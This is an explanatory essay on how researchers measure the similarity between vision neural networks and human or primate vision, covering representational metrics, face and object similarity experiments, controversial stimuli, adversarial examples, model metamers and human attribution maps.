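RSA and CKA compare a model's activity as it stands. Linear prediction lets researchers adjust it first. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, use the method like this:

1. People or monkeys look at images while researchers record responses at many sites in the brain.
2. The researchers run the same images through a model and record one layer's activity.
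3. Using some of the images, they find the weighted sum of the layer's units that best reproduces the responses at each site. A penalty on large weights makes the fit less sensitive to noise.
4. They use those weights to predict the responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the real responses.
5. They adjust the correlation for the noise ceiling. If the correlation is 0.35 and the ceiling is 0.70, for instance, the score is 0.50.

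This method doesn't measure how prominent a feature is in the model. The weights can amplify a feature that barely affects the layer's activity or cancel one that dominates it. Features that the brain lacks also lower a model's score only slightly, because the fit can give them weights close to zero.

The odd-one-out task compares models with people without using brain recordings. A participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million such choices about images from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The model's choice is the image that remains after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Its score is the share of trials on which its choice matches the person's.

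Guessing would score 33 per cent. The noise ceiling is only 67 per cent, because many sets of three have no obvious answer. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, most people would reject the candelabra, but they may disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. The score doesn't measure the reason for a choice. In the first set, a person might reject the candelabra because it isn't an animal, while a model might reject it because it is shiny.

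### Similar faces

In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2022), 26 people arranged 232 pairs of computer-generated faces on a large touchscreen, with pairs of similar faces near the bottom and pairs of dissimilar faces near the top. Participants largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.80 between them. The experimenters then tested how well 16 models predicted these judgements from the distance between the two faces in the model's representation.

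VGG-Face, a face-trained network, did best, but very different models came close. One was the graphics program that had generated the faces. It describes each face by how its shape and colouring differ from the average of 200 scanned heads, and doesn't process images. When 15 of the participants returned six months later to judge new faces, VGG-Face did not significantly outperform two object-trained networks, or even GIST, a simple summary of the edges in each part of a picture.

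The models' predictions correlated with one another at 0.81 on average, so these faces made it hard to tell the models apart. A weighted combination of all 16 models did no better than the best single one. Every face looked straight ahead under the same lighting, and Jozwik and colleagues acknowledge that this makes image-based models harder to reject. GIST, for example, might do much worse if the heads turned.

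Models that recorded only the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, or the distances between them, predicted the judgements poorly. This agrees with the experiments on squeezed photographs and edited features, which also suggested that people don't rely mainly on spacing.

*Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used 707 four-second videos of strangers who varied widely in age, ethnicity, expression and head angle. Online participants arranged about 60 videos at a time, placing similar faces close together. The match between these arrangements and three face-trained networks came close to the noise ceiling in the later intermediate layers, then fell sharply in the final layers, which training had tuned to separate identities. The best layers of face-trained and object-trained networks together explained 27.5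 per cent of the variation in the arrangements, with the face-trained networks accounting for nearly all of it. The final layers explained 5.4 per cent.

People grouped the faces mostly by apparent gender, then by age and ethnicity, which helps explain the drop. These categories were prominent in the networks' intermediate layers but faint in the final ones, perhaps because they do little to distinguish one young woman from another. When Guo and colleagues had people compare faces on more individual attributes, the judgements correlated only very weakly with the networks. The near-ceiling match therefore mostly reflects broad social categories rather than the features that identify a person.

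This also helps reconcile the result with that of Abudarham and colleagues, who found that a face-trained network became most sensitive to critical features in its late layers. They studied the task of telling whether two photographs show the same person. Sorting a varied crowd by appearance is a different task, which a different layer may match best.

Guo and colleagues also compared the networks with brain scans of people watching the videos. No layer of any network correlated above 0.1 with activity in the brain's face-selective areas, where the noise ceiling averaged about 0.4. Intermediate layers again correlated better than final ones, and object-trained networks matched the brain activity about as well as face-trained ones. Guo and colleagues suspect that much of the unexplained activity concerns movement and social judgements. They averaged each network's activity over all 120 frames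 of a video, so the networks could capture little of the movement.

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* (Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues, 2019) analysed recordings from 33 such patients with electrodes at sites that responded more to faces than to places or patterns. The distances between faces in the patients' brain activity matched those in the intermediate layers of VGG-Face, a network trained to identify faces, but not those in its other layers. The match almost disappeared when the network's weights were random. A network of the same design trained on objects matched the brain activity about as well as VGG-Face did, so the network didn't need to learn identities to produce the match.

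Grossman and colleagues then gave VGG-Face altered pictures and compared its activity with the original recordings. Removing the colour or the background did not significantly change the match. Photographs of the same people with their heads turned about 45 degrees weakened it, and profiles eliminated it. The researchers conclude that these brain areas represent what a picture of a face looks like more than whose face it is.

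That conclusion depends on an untested step because the patients never saw the turned heads. Their brain activity might have stayed the same even though the network's activity changed. The patients also only had to notice repeated pictures, which doesn't require recognising anyone. Each set contained just ten faces, and in one of the three sets the match was not statistically significant after correction. The recordings and brain scans together give little reason to think that a network whose geometry resembles the brain's also identifies people by the same features.

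### Similar objects

Among the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested in 2022, those that were better at recognizing objects agreed with people only slightly more. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was just 0.10. Agreement depended heavily on a network's training images and training target, and hardly at all on its size and design. The researchers found the same pattern in two other experiments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

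They then tried to improve the match by using people's choices to fit a linear transformation of each model's activity, which they tested on objects left out of the fitting. The best models, trained on images with text or on a huge collection of labelled photographs, reached 60 to 61.5 per cent, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. The vision-language models scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data would close the gap.

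The remaining mismatch was concentrated in certain concepts, such as sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. Networks represented food and animals much as people did. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) later used an enlarged THINGS dataset, with 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, to train models to match human judgements more closely.

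A person and a network can also choose the same odd one out for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied this in VGG-16, an older network trained to recognize objects. They collected 20 million choices from the network and compared them with 4.7 million from people. For each set, they looked for a small number of dimensions that could predict the choices. Each dimension is a score for how strongly an image shows some property. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

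Two experts labelled the dimensions without knowing which came from people and which from the network. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something was related to food. The network's were more often about appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or a mix of appearance and meaning. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ. People's animal dimension picked out animals consistently, while the network's closest equivalent missed some animals and gave high scores to cages and wire mesh.

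RSA gave a moderate correlation of 0.55 between people and the network but revealed none of this. To find out what drove individual choices, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

CLIP also leaned towards appearance, though less strongly than VGG-16, which weakens the objection that the result comes from using VGG-16, a poor stand-in for current models. A better objection is that the task invites people to think about what objects are for. Mahner and colleagues accept that people may recognise an object mainly by its appearance and consider its meaning when they compare it with others. If so, the difference would lie partly in how people judge similarity, and less in how they see.

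Comparisons with brain recordings give somewhat different results about what improves a model. Gokce and colleagues tested how well more than 600 models predicted eight sets of recordings from people and monkeys. Predictions improved with model size and even more with the number of training images, but the gains levelled off on every set. Designs that scored clearly differently after a little training scored similarly after a lot. Linsley and colleagues reported that the networks most accurate at classifying images had become worse at predicting brain recordings.

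Training a vision transformer directly on brain recordings raised its average score only slightly, from 0.529 to 0.535, and lowered its object recognition accuracy from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Using more images to fit the weights had a much larger effect, with scores rising steadily as images were added. The same model can therefore look more or less like a brain depending on how long the recording sessions were. Recording quality also affects the scores. Even after adjustment for noise, linear predictions scored 0.80 on one set of recordings from monkey neurons and 0.25 on one set from electrodes on people's scalps.

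### Do capable systems converge?

If models with different designs predict brain activity equally well, there may be a best way to represent the visual world that any capable system will find. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

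*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect convergence. The harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, and the more those networks must have in common. The paper makes this precise by defining two kinds of match between layers. In a weak match, a linear formula converts one layer's activity into the other's. In a strong match, individual units correspond one to one, apart from their scale.

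A weak match usually allows the units to differ. Suppose one network has units that compute *x* and *y*, and another has units that compute *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. A linear formula converts either pair into the other, so the networks match. But many networks replace negative values with zero before passing them on. The first network's outputs then bend where *x* or *y* crosses zero, and the second's bend where *x* + *y* or *x* − *y* does. A linear formula can't move a bend, so the networks no longer match after this step. If two networks match both before and after it, their bends must be in the same places, which means their units are the same.

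Yamins and Nayebi proved a general version of this argument. When two networks match weakly at two neighbouring layers, the share of units that match one to one is at least *m* ÷ *d*, where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the fewest that a network of that design can use there to solve the task. If the task requires at least 800 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 80 per cent of the units must correspond. They also proved that a match at the final layer implies matches at the earlier layers, provided that the networks contain no redundant units and their weights are not among some extremely rare exceptions.

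The backwards argument is hard to apply to people and vision models. It starts from a match at the final layer, but people and models still make different mistakes on the same images. Yamins and Nayebi have a version that tolerates small mismatches, but its guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows. They also leave it to future work to check whether brains are free of redundancy in the required sense. Human vision also has to guide movement and social life, and it didn't develop to sort photographs into categories, so the constraints on people may be quite different from those on a network trained to recognize objects.

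The experimental evidence is mixed too. Gokce and colleagues found a levelling-off, which suggests that models are becoming more like one another, but they could do that without becoming more like people. In the odd-one-out task, the best models of 2022 clustered several points below the ceiling. Guo and colleagues tested three face-trained networks and found correlations above 0.7 between their middle layers, but only 0.35 to 0.66 between their final layers, which are closest to the output. The final layers differed more even though all three networks had learned to identify people. Guo and colleagues suggest that final layers may retain quirks of the training photographs.

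We can therefore reasonably expect similar networks trained extensively on the same task to converge. That networks and people also converge is still a hypothesis, and the metrics for testing it have their own problems.

### How a score can mislead

The largest patterns in a system's activity can dominate CKA. Suppose that activity in a brain area varies in two independent ways. A strong pattern separates faces from houses, and a weak pattern, with a tenth of the strong one's variance, separates one person from another. A model that reproduces only the strong pattern can't tell people apart, but it still gets a CKA of 10 ÷ √(10² + 1²), or about 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match.

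*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this behaviour mathematically and shows that other metrics are less prone to it. Angular Procrustes, for example, rotates one system's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible, then converts the remaining angle into a score between 0 and 1. It gives the same faulty model a score of about 0.80.

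Cloos and colleagues tested how high a similarity score can go without the relevant information. They started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains. As they did, they checked whether a decoder could read task information from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to colour or motion. For one set of recordings, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the decoder still did worse than on the real recordings.

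Also, no single score reliably counted as good. In one set of recordings, an angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for the artificial data to carry most of the task information, but another set required more than 0.8. The procedure that produced these data was designed to raise the score, so the results show that high scores can arise this way, but not how often they do in ordinary models. Lampinen and colleagues' work on easy and hard features suggests that the same thing can happen in trained networks.

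Two systems may carry the same information but organise it differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 20 small networks to read handwritten digits in the usual way, and another 20 with an added pressure for each unit to specialise in a single digit. Both groups were about 98.5 per cent accurate.

| Comparison with ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
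|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The specialised networks had sharply separated groups of units, while units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees. RSA and CKA did not detect this difference. The specialised networks also did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits, getting 28 per cent right compared with 32 per cent for the ordinary networks. Their scores on clear digits did not predict this gap.

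This experiment doesn't refute contravariance theory, because reading digits is easy and the theory allows easy tasks to have many different solutions. Recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex may be a harder problem for the theory. Bertram and colleagues needed only a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons to bring all their standard metrics close to the maximum, which suggests a lot of redundancy, at least for the images and patterns the mice saw.

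The metrics agree only moderately. In a comparison by Soni and colleagues across a large collection of models, cited by Yamins and Nayebi, linear prediction scores correlated with RSA at 0.73 and with CKA at 0.67, while RSA and CKA correlated at 0.64. Squaring these figures shows that one metric accounts for only 41 to 53 per cent of the variation in another, so the choice of metric partly determines which model scores highest.

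Redundant units are one reason these measures can disagree. Adding 99 copies of a unit to a layer would add no information, and linear prediction could compensate by changing the weights, but in RSA and CKA that unit would count a hundred times. Uneven recordings have a similar effect, because electrodes may pick up many neurons of one kind and few of another.

Recording too few neurons can also make a score too low. Researchers can measure every unit in a network but only a small share of the neurons in a brain area. Kang and colleagues show that small samples mix up the weaker patterns of activity and systematically reduce CKA. When they compared a small random sample of a network's activity with the activity of the whole layer, the score was low even though both came from the same network. They propose a correction, which works best for the strongest patterns and assumes that the strength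 of the others declines in a regular way. Without a correction, a poor match between a model and a brain may be mostly due to the small number of neurons recorded.

### What a sound measurement reports

Each metric misses something different, so a sound study reports several. Disagreements between them can also be useful. A model that does well at linear prediction and badly on RSA probably contains much of the brain area's information but weights it differently. Removing the strongest patterns and comparing the rest would show whether a high CKA score depends on a few broad categories.

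Each score also needs a noise ceiling and a lower baseline, such as the score of an untrained network. Without the baseline, readers can't tell how much of a match comes from training.

Researchers should test the model on images that they didn't use to fit weights or to choose a layer. Trying every layer and reporting the best one on the same images inflates the score, so Gokce and colleagues chose each layer using only the training images. Ideally, the test images should also differ in kind from the training images, because a model that predicts judgements of front-facing portraits may not predict judgements of turned heads. When ordinary images can't distinguish between candidate models, researchers can construct controversial stimuli, which are images on which the models' predictions conflict.

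Even with these precautions, identifying which features produced the similarity requires a causal test, in which people and the model respond to the same edited images. Mahner and colleagues tested only the model this way, using images of objects. When they changed colour, shape and background, the network's dimensions mostly responded as their labels predicted. But those dimensions still diverged from people's on other images, so a full test has to show people the edited images too.

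## Images built to separate models from people

Two models that rely on different features often give the same answers on ordinary photographs, as with the cows on grass and the camels on sand. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives a subtler example. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with more expensive cameras, so a network could tell pets from wild animals by the traces each kind of camera leaves.

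Random pairs of faces pose the same problem. Two faces with very different shapes usually differ in colouring and raw pixels too, so a network that compares pixels can rank the pairs in much the same order as a network that compares three-dimensional shape. This may be why so many different models predicted people's judgements about equally well in the experiment by Jozwik and colleagues.

Controversial stimuli avoid this problem because the models give conflicting answers to them. A person's answer can match at most one of two models, so it is evidence against at least one of them.

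### Digits that two models read differently

Golan and colleagues began with handwritten digits. A program started from random noise and adjusted the pixels little by little to raise a score. For an image that model A should read as a 7 and model B as a 3, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

min { *p*A(7), 1 − *p*A(3), *p*B(3), 1 − *p*B(7) }

Here *p*A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. Suppose A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.80 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 7. The four numbers are then 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, and the score is the smallest of them, 0.80. If B gave only 0.10 for a 3, the score could be no higher than 0.10. The experimenters required a score of at least 0.75.

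Thirty people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits, rating how likely it was that each digit was present. The images designed to make two ordinary classifiers disagree mostly looked like no digit to people, which was evidence against both classifiers as models of human judgement. Of the nine models, a generative one predicted the ratings best. It had learned what each digit looks like and favoured the digit that best accounted for the image. No model reached the noise ceiling, and on the ordinary digits the generative model predicted people's ratings less well than the classifiers did.

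A second experiment tested seven models and 60 people on small photographs in ten categories. The best model overall had learned both to label images and to estimate how probable an image is. But on the controversial images alone, it did not significantly outperform networks that had learned to resist slight alterations to an image. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an August 2026 interview, Kriegeskorte draws the firm conclusion that generative processing plays an important role in human vision, which the experiment with digits supports better than the one with photographs.

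### Six networks and 864 people

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* reports the largest test of this kind on faces. The experimenters trained six networks of the same design, VGG-16, so that only the task and the training images differed:

- Two networks learned to identify people, one from photographs and one from computer-generated faces.
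- Two learned to compress a picture of a face into 500 numbers and rebuild it, again with one trained on photographs and one on computer-generated faces.
- One learned inverse rendering, which means working out the settings that a graphics program had used to draw a face, such as its shape, colouring, expression, head angle and lighting.
- One learned to sort photographs of objects into categories.

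The 864 participants arranged pairs of faces by similarity, as in Jozwik and colleagues' experiment, but only six pairs at a time. Each participant saw either computer-generated faces looking straight ahead, computer-generated faces with the two heads in each pair turned 45 degrees apart, or photorealistic faces from an image generator. Within each group, half saw random pairs and half saw controversial ones.

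To make the controversial pairs, the experimenters trained several copies of each network from different random starting weights. A program then adjusted the faces until copies of the same network ranked the pairs alike and different networks ranked them differently. Without the copies, the disagreements between networks might have reflected quirks of a single training run. Limits on the adjustments kept the images looking like faces.

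| Test faces | Closest to people on random pairs | Closest to people on controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, facing forward | No significant differences | Four networks tied, ahead of the identity and rebuilding networks trained on computer-generated faces |
| Computer-generated, heads turned | Inverse rendering; identity (computer-generated faces); rebuilding (photographs) | Inverse rendering; rebuilding (photographs) |
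| Photorealistic | Identity (photographs) | Identity (photographs); objects |

With all the conditions combined, the networks trained on inverse rendering, identity from photographs, and objects tied for first place. The experimenters suggest that people judge facial similarity both by working out what caused an image and by ignoring irrelevant variation, such as lighting.

The training images complicate that reading. The inverse-rendering network had learned from images made with the same graphics program as two of the three kinds of test faces, and it did best on those two. The identity network, trained on photographs, did best on the photorealistic faces, but on computer-generated faces with turned heads it beat only one other network. The experimenters acknowledge that similarity between training and test images may explain some of these differences. The object network's result is harder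 to explain this way, since nobody had trained it to tell faces apart. Much of what makes two faces look alike to people may therefore come from features useful for recognising things in general.

Middle layers matched people best on computer-generated faces looking straight ahead, while late layers matched them best on photorealistic faces. So no single layer of these networks can be treated as the representation people use.

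Every network stayed below the noise ceiling. The experimenters measured the shortfall on a scale that leaves small correlations almost unchanged and spreads out large ones. The best network fell short by 0.14 on random forward-facing pairs and 0.25 on controversial ones. With the heads turned, the best network's shortfall was 0.50 on random pairs and 0.47 on controversial ones. At least for the best network, turning the heads exposed a larger mismatch than optimising the faces did. Optimisation was more useful for telling the networks apart.

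### Classifiers that resist attack

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it while people see little or no difference. Developers can make a network more resistant through adversarial training, which trains it to give the original answer for altered images. When Golan and colleagues compared such networks with ordinary ones, people's judgments tended to agree with those of the resistant network.

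Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four adversarially robust networks using images designed to make two of them disagree. Earlier images of this kind often resembled no object, and a network trained only to tell objects apart can't be expected to classify such images sensibly. Reznik and colleagues therefore used an image generator that produced object-like forms. A search program varied the generator's input until one network classified the image as, for example, "lion" and the other as "race car".

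The set contained 1,008 images in eight categories. Ten of the 60 participants judged each image, choosing between the two networks' labels. On the images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of people's choices, where guessing would match 50 per cent. The majority choice of the other nine people who judged the image predicted an individual's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

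The networks' figures look poor partly because of how the images were chosen. On each image, the two networks give opposite answers and the person has only those two answers to choose from, so every choice matches exactly one network. If people agree with one network 58 per cent of the time, they agree with the other 42 per cent of the time. The average across all the contests must therefore be 50 per cent, however well or badly the networks match people, and the four published figures do average 50.0.

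A single network could still have scored well. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network matched 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the choices on its own images. The other three would have had to average about 38 per cent. The near-equal scores therefore show that no network was much closer to people than the others, but we can't tell from them how far all four are from people.

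Networks that were not used to make the images provide a fairer test, because their average agreement with people is not forced to be 50 per cent. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other resistant networks on all the images. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2 per cent. The images were still deliberately difficult, since two resistant networks had already disagreed on each one, so the 14-point gap is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. It does show that people could agree on images where these networks often disagreed with them.

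Networks that were more resistant to adversarial changes were not significantly closer to people in their judgments. Adversarial training only requires a network to keep its answer when a training image changes slightly. It doesn't directly teach the network where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should lie for larger changes, which people still judge fairly consistently.

### Different images, same activity

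Other constructed images, called model metamers, reveal what a model discards on the way to its answer. A model metamer is made to produce nearly the same activity in a model as a natural image, though the two may look different to people. This is possible because different inputs can produce the same output. For example, a unit that adds the brightness of two pixels outputs 8 for brightnesses of 2 and 6, and also for 5 and 3, so later layers that depend on this unit alone respond the same way to both.

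Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made and tested metamers as follows:

1. They recorded the activity of one layer in response to a photograph.
2. They started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until the layer's activity closely matched that recording.
3. They checked that the match was much closer than between two random photographs, and that the model gave the metamer and the original photograph the same label.
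4. They asked people which of 16 categories the metamer belonged to.

If a model discards only information that people can do without, people should recognise its metamers. But across ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from later layers less often, and their accuracy for the latest layers was close to the 1 in 16 expected from guessing. Many late metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Networks trained on images with altered textures, to make them rely more on shape, did too, so texture bias can't be the whole explanation.

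Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, whereas training with random alterations of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people found metamers from late layers harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, greater resistance to attack did not significantly predict more recognisable metamers.

Like people, other networks usually couldn't recognise metamers from a standard network's late layers. Across many networks and layers, the metamers that people found hard were also hard for other models. This suggests that much of the mismatch with people is peculiar to each network. Reznik and colleagues found something similar: each of their four networks matched people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time on images made to split the other three. Tests that use images designed for other models can therefore miss a network's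 own peculiarities.

People might have private metamers too, but nobody can check, because making one would require detailed access to a person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues doubt that private metamers are unavoidable, since changes to training or design greatly reduced them in networks. That argument is reasonable for recognition systems in general, but it doesn't establish what a particular person's brain discards.

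A model could also pass the test without recognising anything, because one that merely copied its input would produce perfectly recognisable metamers. Failing the test shows that the model's features aren't enough to account for what people recognise, but the brain may still have those features.

### Useful features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network misclassifies adversarial examples because it has learned real regularities in photographs that people don't notice. Many researchers had previously treated these examples as glitches.

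"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after the most damaging small change allowed to each image. Suppose the average is 0.8 for ear shape and small changes can lower it by at most 0.1, while the average for a faint pattern in the fur is 0.3 and small changes can lower it by 0.5. Ear shape is robust because its average stays positive, at 0.7. The fur pattern is useful but non-robust because its average falls to −0.2, which points to the wrong category.

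Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification. They slightly altered each training image so that an existing network assigned it to a new category, then relabelled the image with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on small images (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
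|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new category set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The altered images looked mislabelled to people, so the new network should have learned almost nothing from visible features in the random condition. Yet it classified 63.3 per cent of the small images correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten categories. A little information from visible features may have leaked into that condition. Under the fixed rule, which might relabel every dog as a cat, visible features consistently indicated the wrong category, so any leak should have lowered the score. The network still reached 43.7 per cent, which is strong evidence that the hidden patterns are useful on ordinary images.

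This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both have learned the same hidden pattern, changing it affects both. The account doesn't explain every case, since Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a real feature should be useful however a network learns. They made one set of small images that kept only robust features and another that kept only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching different views of an image, by filling in hidden patches and by removing noise. Under all four methods, networks trained on robust features reached at least 79 per cent of the accuracy of networks trained the same way on ordinary images. Networks trained on non-robust features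 did well with labels, but reached only 31 per cent under their worst method.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that depend on the training method. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that the features capture anything essential about cats or dogs. But for comparing networks with people, a shortcut still counts as a feature, because a classifier trained with labels can use it to decide what a photograph shows.

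### Perturbations that affect people

Some features that sway networks can also sway people. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments, including one by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in which images optimised to control the activity or answers of adversarially trained networks also affected people's judgements. Related experiments found effects on activity in monkeys' visual cortex. Golan and colleagues found a hint of this overlap with digits. Images made to conflict with one adversarially trained network contained traces of recognisable digits, and people tended to read them as that network did.

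These results are good evidence that people and adversarially trained networks share some sensitivities. They are much weaker evidence that people respond to the hidden patterns that ordinary networks use, because adversarial training discourages a network from relying on them. Reznik and colleagues point out that partial overlap is enough for an effect to carry over from a network to people. The same change can make both slightly more likely to label an image "dog", even if the boundary of that category differs between them.

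Each person's vision may also have its own weaknesses, as Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015, but these experiments would miss them. Experimenters can search through thousands of images for one that a particular network misclassifies, but they can't run the same search on a particular brain. If people do have such weaknesses, testing people and a network on images designed to make the network fail exaggerates the difference between them.

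### From artificial images to ordinary ones

A search program is designed to find failures, so the number it finds doesn't measure how often a model fails in normal use. Two separate questions are whether a model's performance on constructed images predicts the pattern of its ordinary failures, and whether people can guess its answers to those images.

Within one kind of face, controversial pairs mostly ranked the six networks in the same order as random pairs did, and they made the differences larger. But the order changed between computer-generated and photorealistic faces. For digits, the model closest to people on the full set was no longer the closest on ordinary examples alone. An experiment on constructed images can therefore identify a difference between two models without showing which is more like people on other images.

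A model's metamers are a poor guide to its ordinary errors. Feather and colleagues compared 26 vision models on images unlike their training photographs, such as silhouettes, line drawings and damaged pictures. How recognisable a model's metamers were to people did not correlate significantly with its accuracy on two benchmarks (−0.16 and −0.17) or with how well it predicted brain recordings.

The relabelling experiment is the most direct evidence that features people can't see help a network classify ordinary photographs correctly, because Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on unaltered images. These features cause no noticeable errors as long as they indicate the same answer as the animal's ears or outline. In Golan and colleagues' example, the network that had learned about cameras would make mistakes once people began photographing wild animals with their phones, even if nobody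 constructed an image to fool it.

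## What interpretability tools find inside vision models

A network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image can pass every test on ordinary photographs. To detect this without building special images, researchers have to examine the network itself. Some interpretability tools, such as attribution maps, show which parts of an image the network bases its decision on. Others divide the network's activity into single units or combinations of units and try to identify what each responds to.

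### Maps of what people find useful

An attribution map can only be compared with people if there is a human map to set beside it. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected such maps through an online game called ClickMe:

1. A player saw a photograph from ImageNet with the object's category written above it.
2. The player painted over the parts that seemed most informative for recognising the object.
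3. A network saw only the painted parts, slightly enlarged, and tried to name the object.
4. The round ended when the network succeeded or when seven seconds had passed. Players earned more points for faster rounds.

The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. They nearly always painted the faces of animals, even snakes, and favoured vehicle parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

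The players' maps strongly resembled those from an earlier version of the game in which a second person did the guessing, which suggests that players had not just learned what helps a network. In another test, people saw partly hidden pictures flash up and had about half a second to decide whether each one showed an animal. They reached their best accuracy once they could see 40 per cent of the painted area, which was 6 per cent of the picture. Another group saw the regions that attract attention when people look at a picture with no task in mind, and did not reach their best accuracy until the whole picture was visible. The painted regions therefore contain enough information for a quick decision, though people may use other regions too when they can see everything.

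Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 networks in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. A gradient map records how much a very slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for a category. For each photograph, the researchers ranked the pixels in both maps by importance and correlated the ranks. ClickMe maps from two halves of the players correlated at 0.66, so the researchers divided each network's correlation with the ClickMe maps by 0.66.

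DenseNet121 matched people best, reaching 38 per cent of that ceiling, a raw correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8 per cent, reached only 22 per cent of the ceiling, the same as a network with 63 per cent accuracy. As a baseline, Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps into one, which is mostly a blob in the middle because photographers tend to centre their subjects. This average map takes no account of what is in the picture, yet only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than it did.

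### More accurate, less alike

In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues compared networks with these maps and with two sets of recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. In all three comparisons, networks became more like primates as their accuracy rose to a certain point, then less like them as it rose further.

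| Comparison | Network at the turning point |
|---|---|
| Predicting how strongly monkey neurons respond to whole images | A convolutional network with recurrent connections |
| Predicting how monkey neurons respond to different parts of an image | TResNet, a convolutional network |
| Matching the ClickMe maps | An adversarially trained ResNet-50 |

In the first comparison, the turning point came at about 70 per cent ImageNet accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet, predicted those responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 explained about half of the variation in the human maps, and the match fell steeply among more accurate networks.

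Linsley and colleagues also looked for design choices that could explain the decline. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training images tended to go with better predictions of the neurons. Among the more accurate ones, none of the factors they examined explained the differences, including size, number of layers, training data and whether the network was a transformer. So the switch from convolutional networks to transformers doesn't explain the decline by itself.

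Their explanation is that the most accurate networks have found features that people don't use, such as background textures, watermarks and statistics of the whole picture. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) describe a vision transformer that used the grass around a hare, while people marked almost nothing but its head. Some of these features may be specific to ImageNet, whose labels contain mistakes. Fel and colleagues think recent gains in accuracy may come partly from exploiting shortcuts in the dataset.

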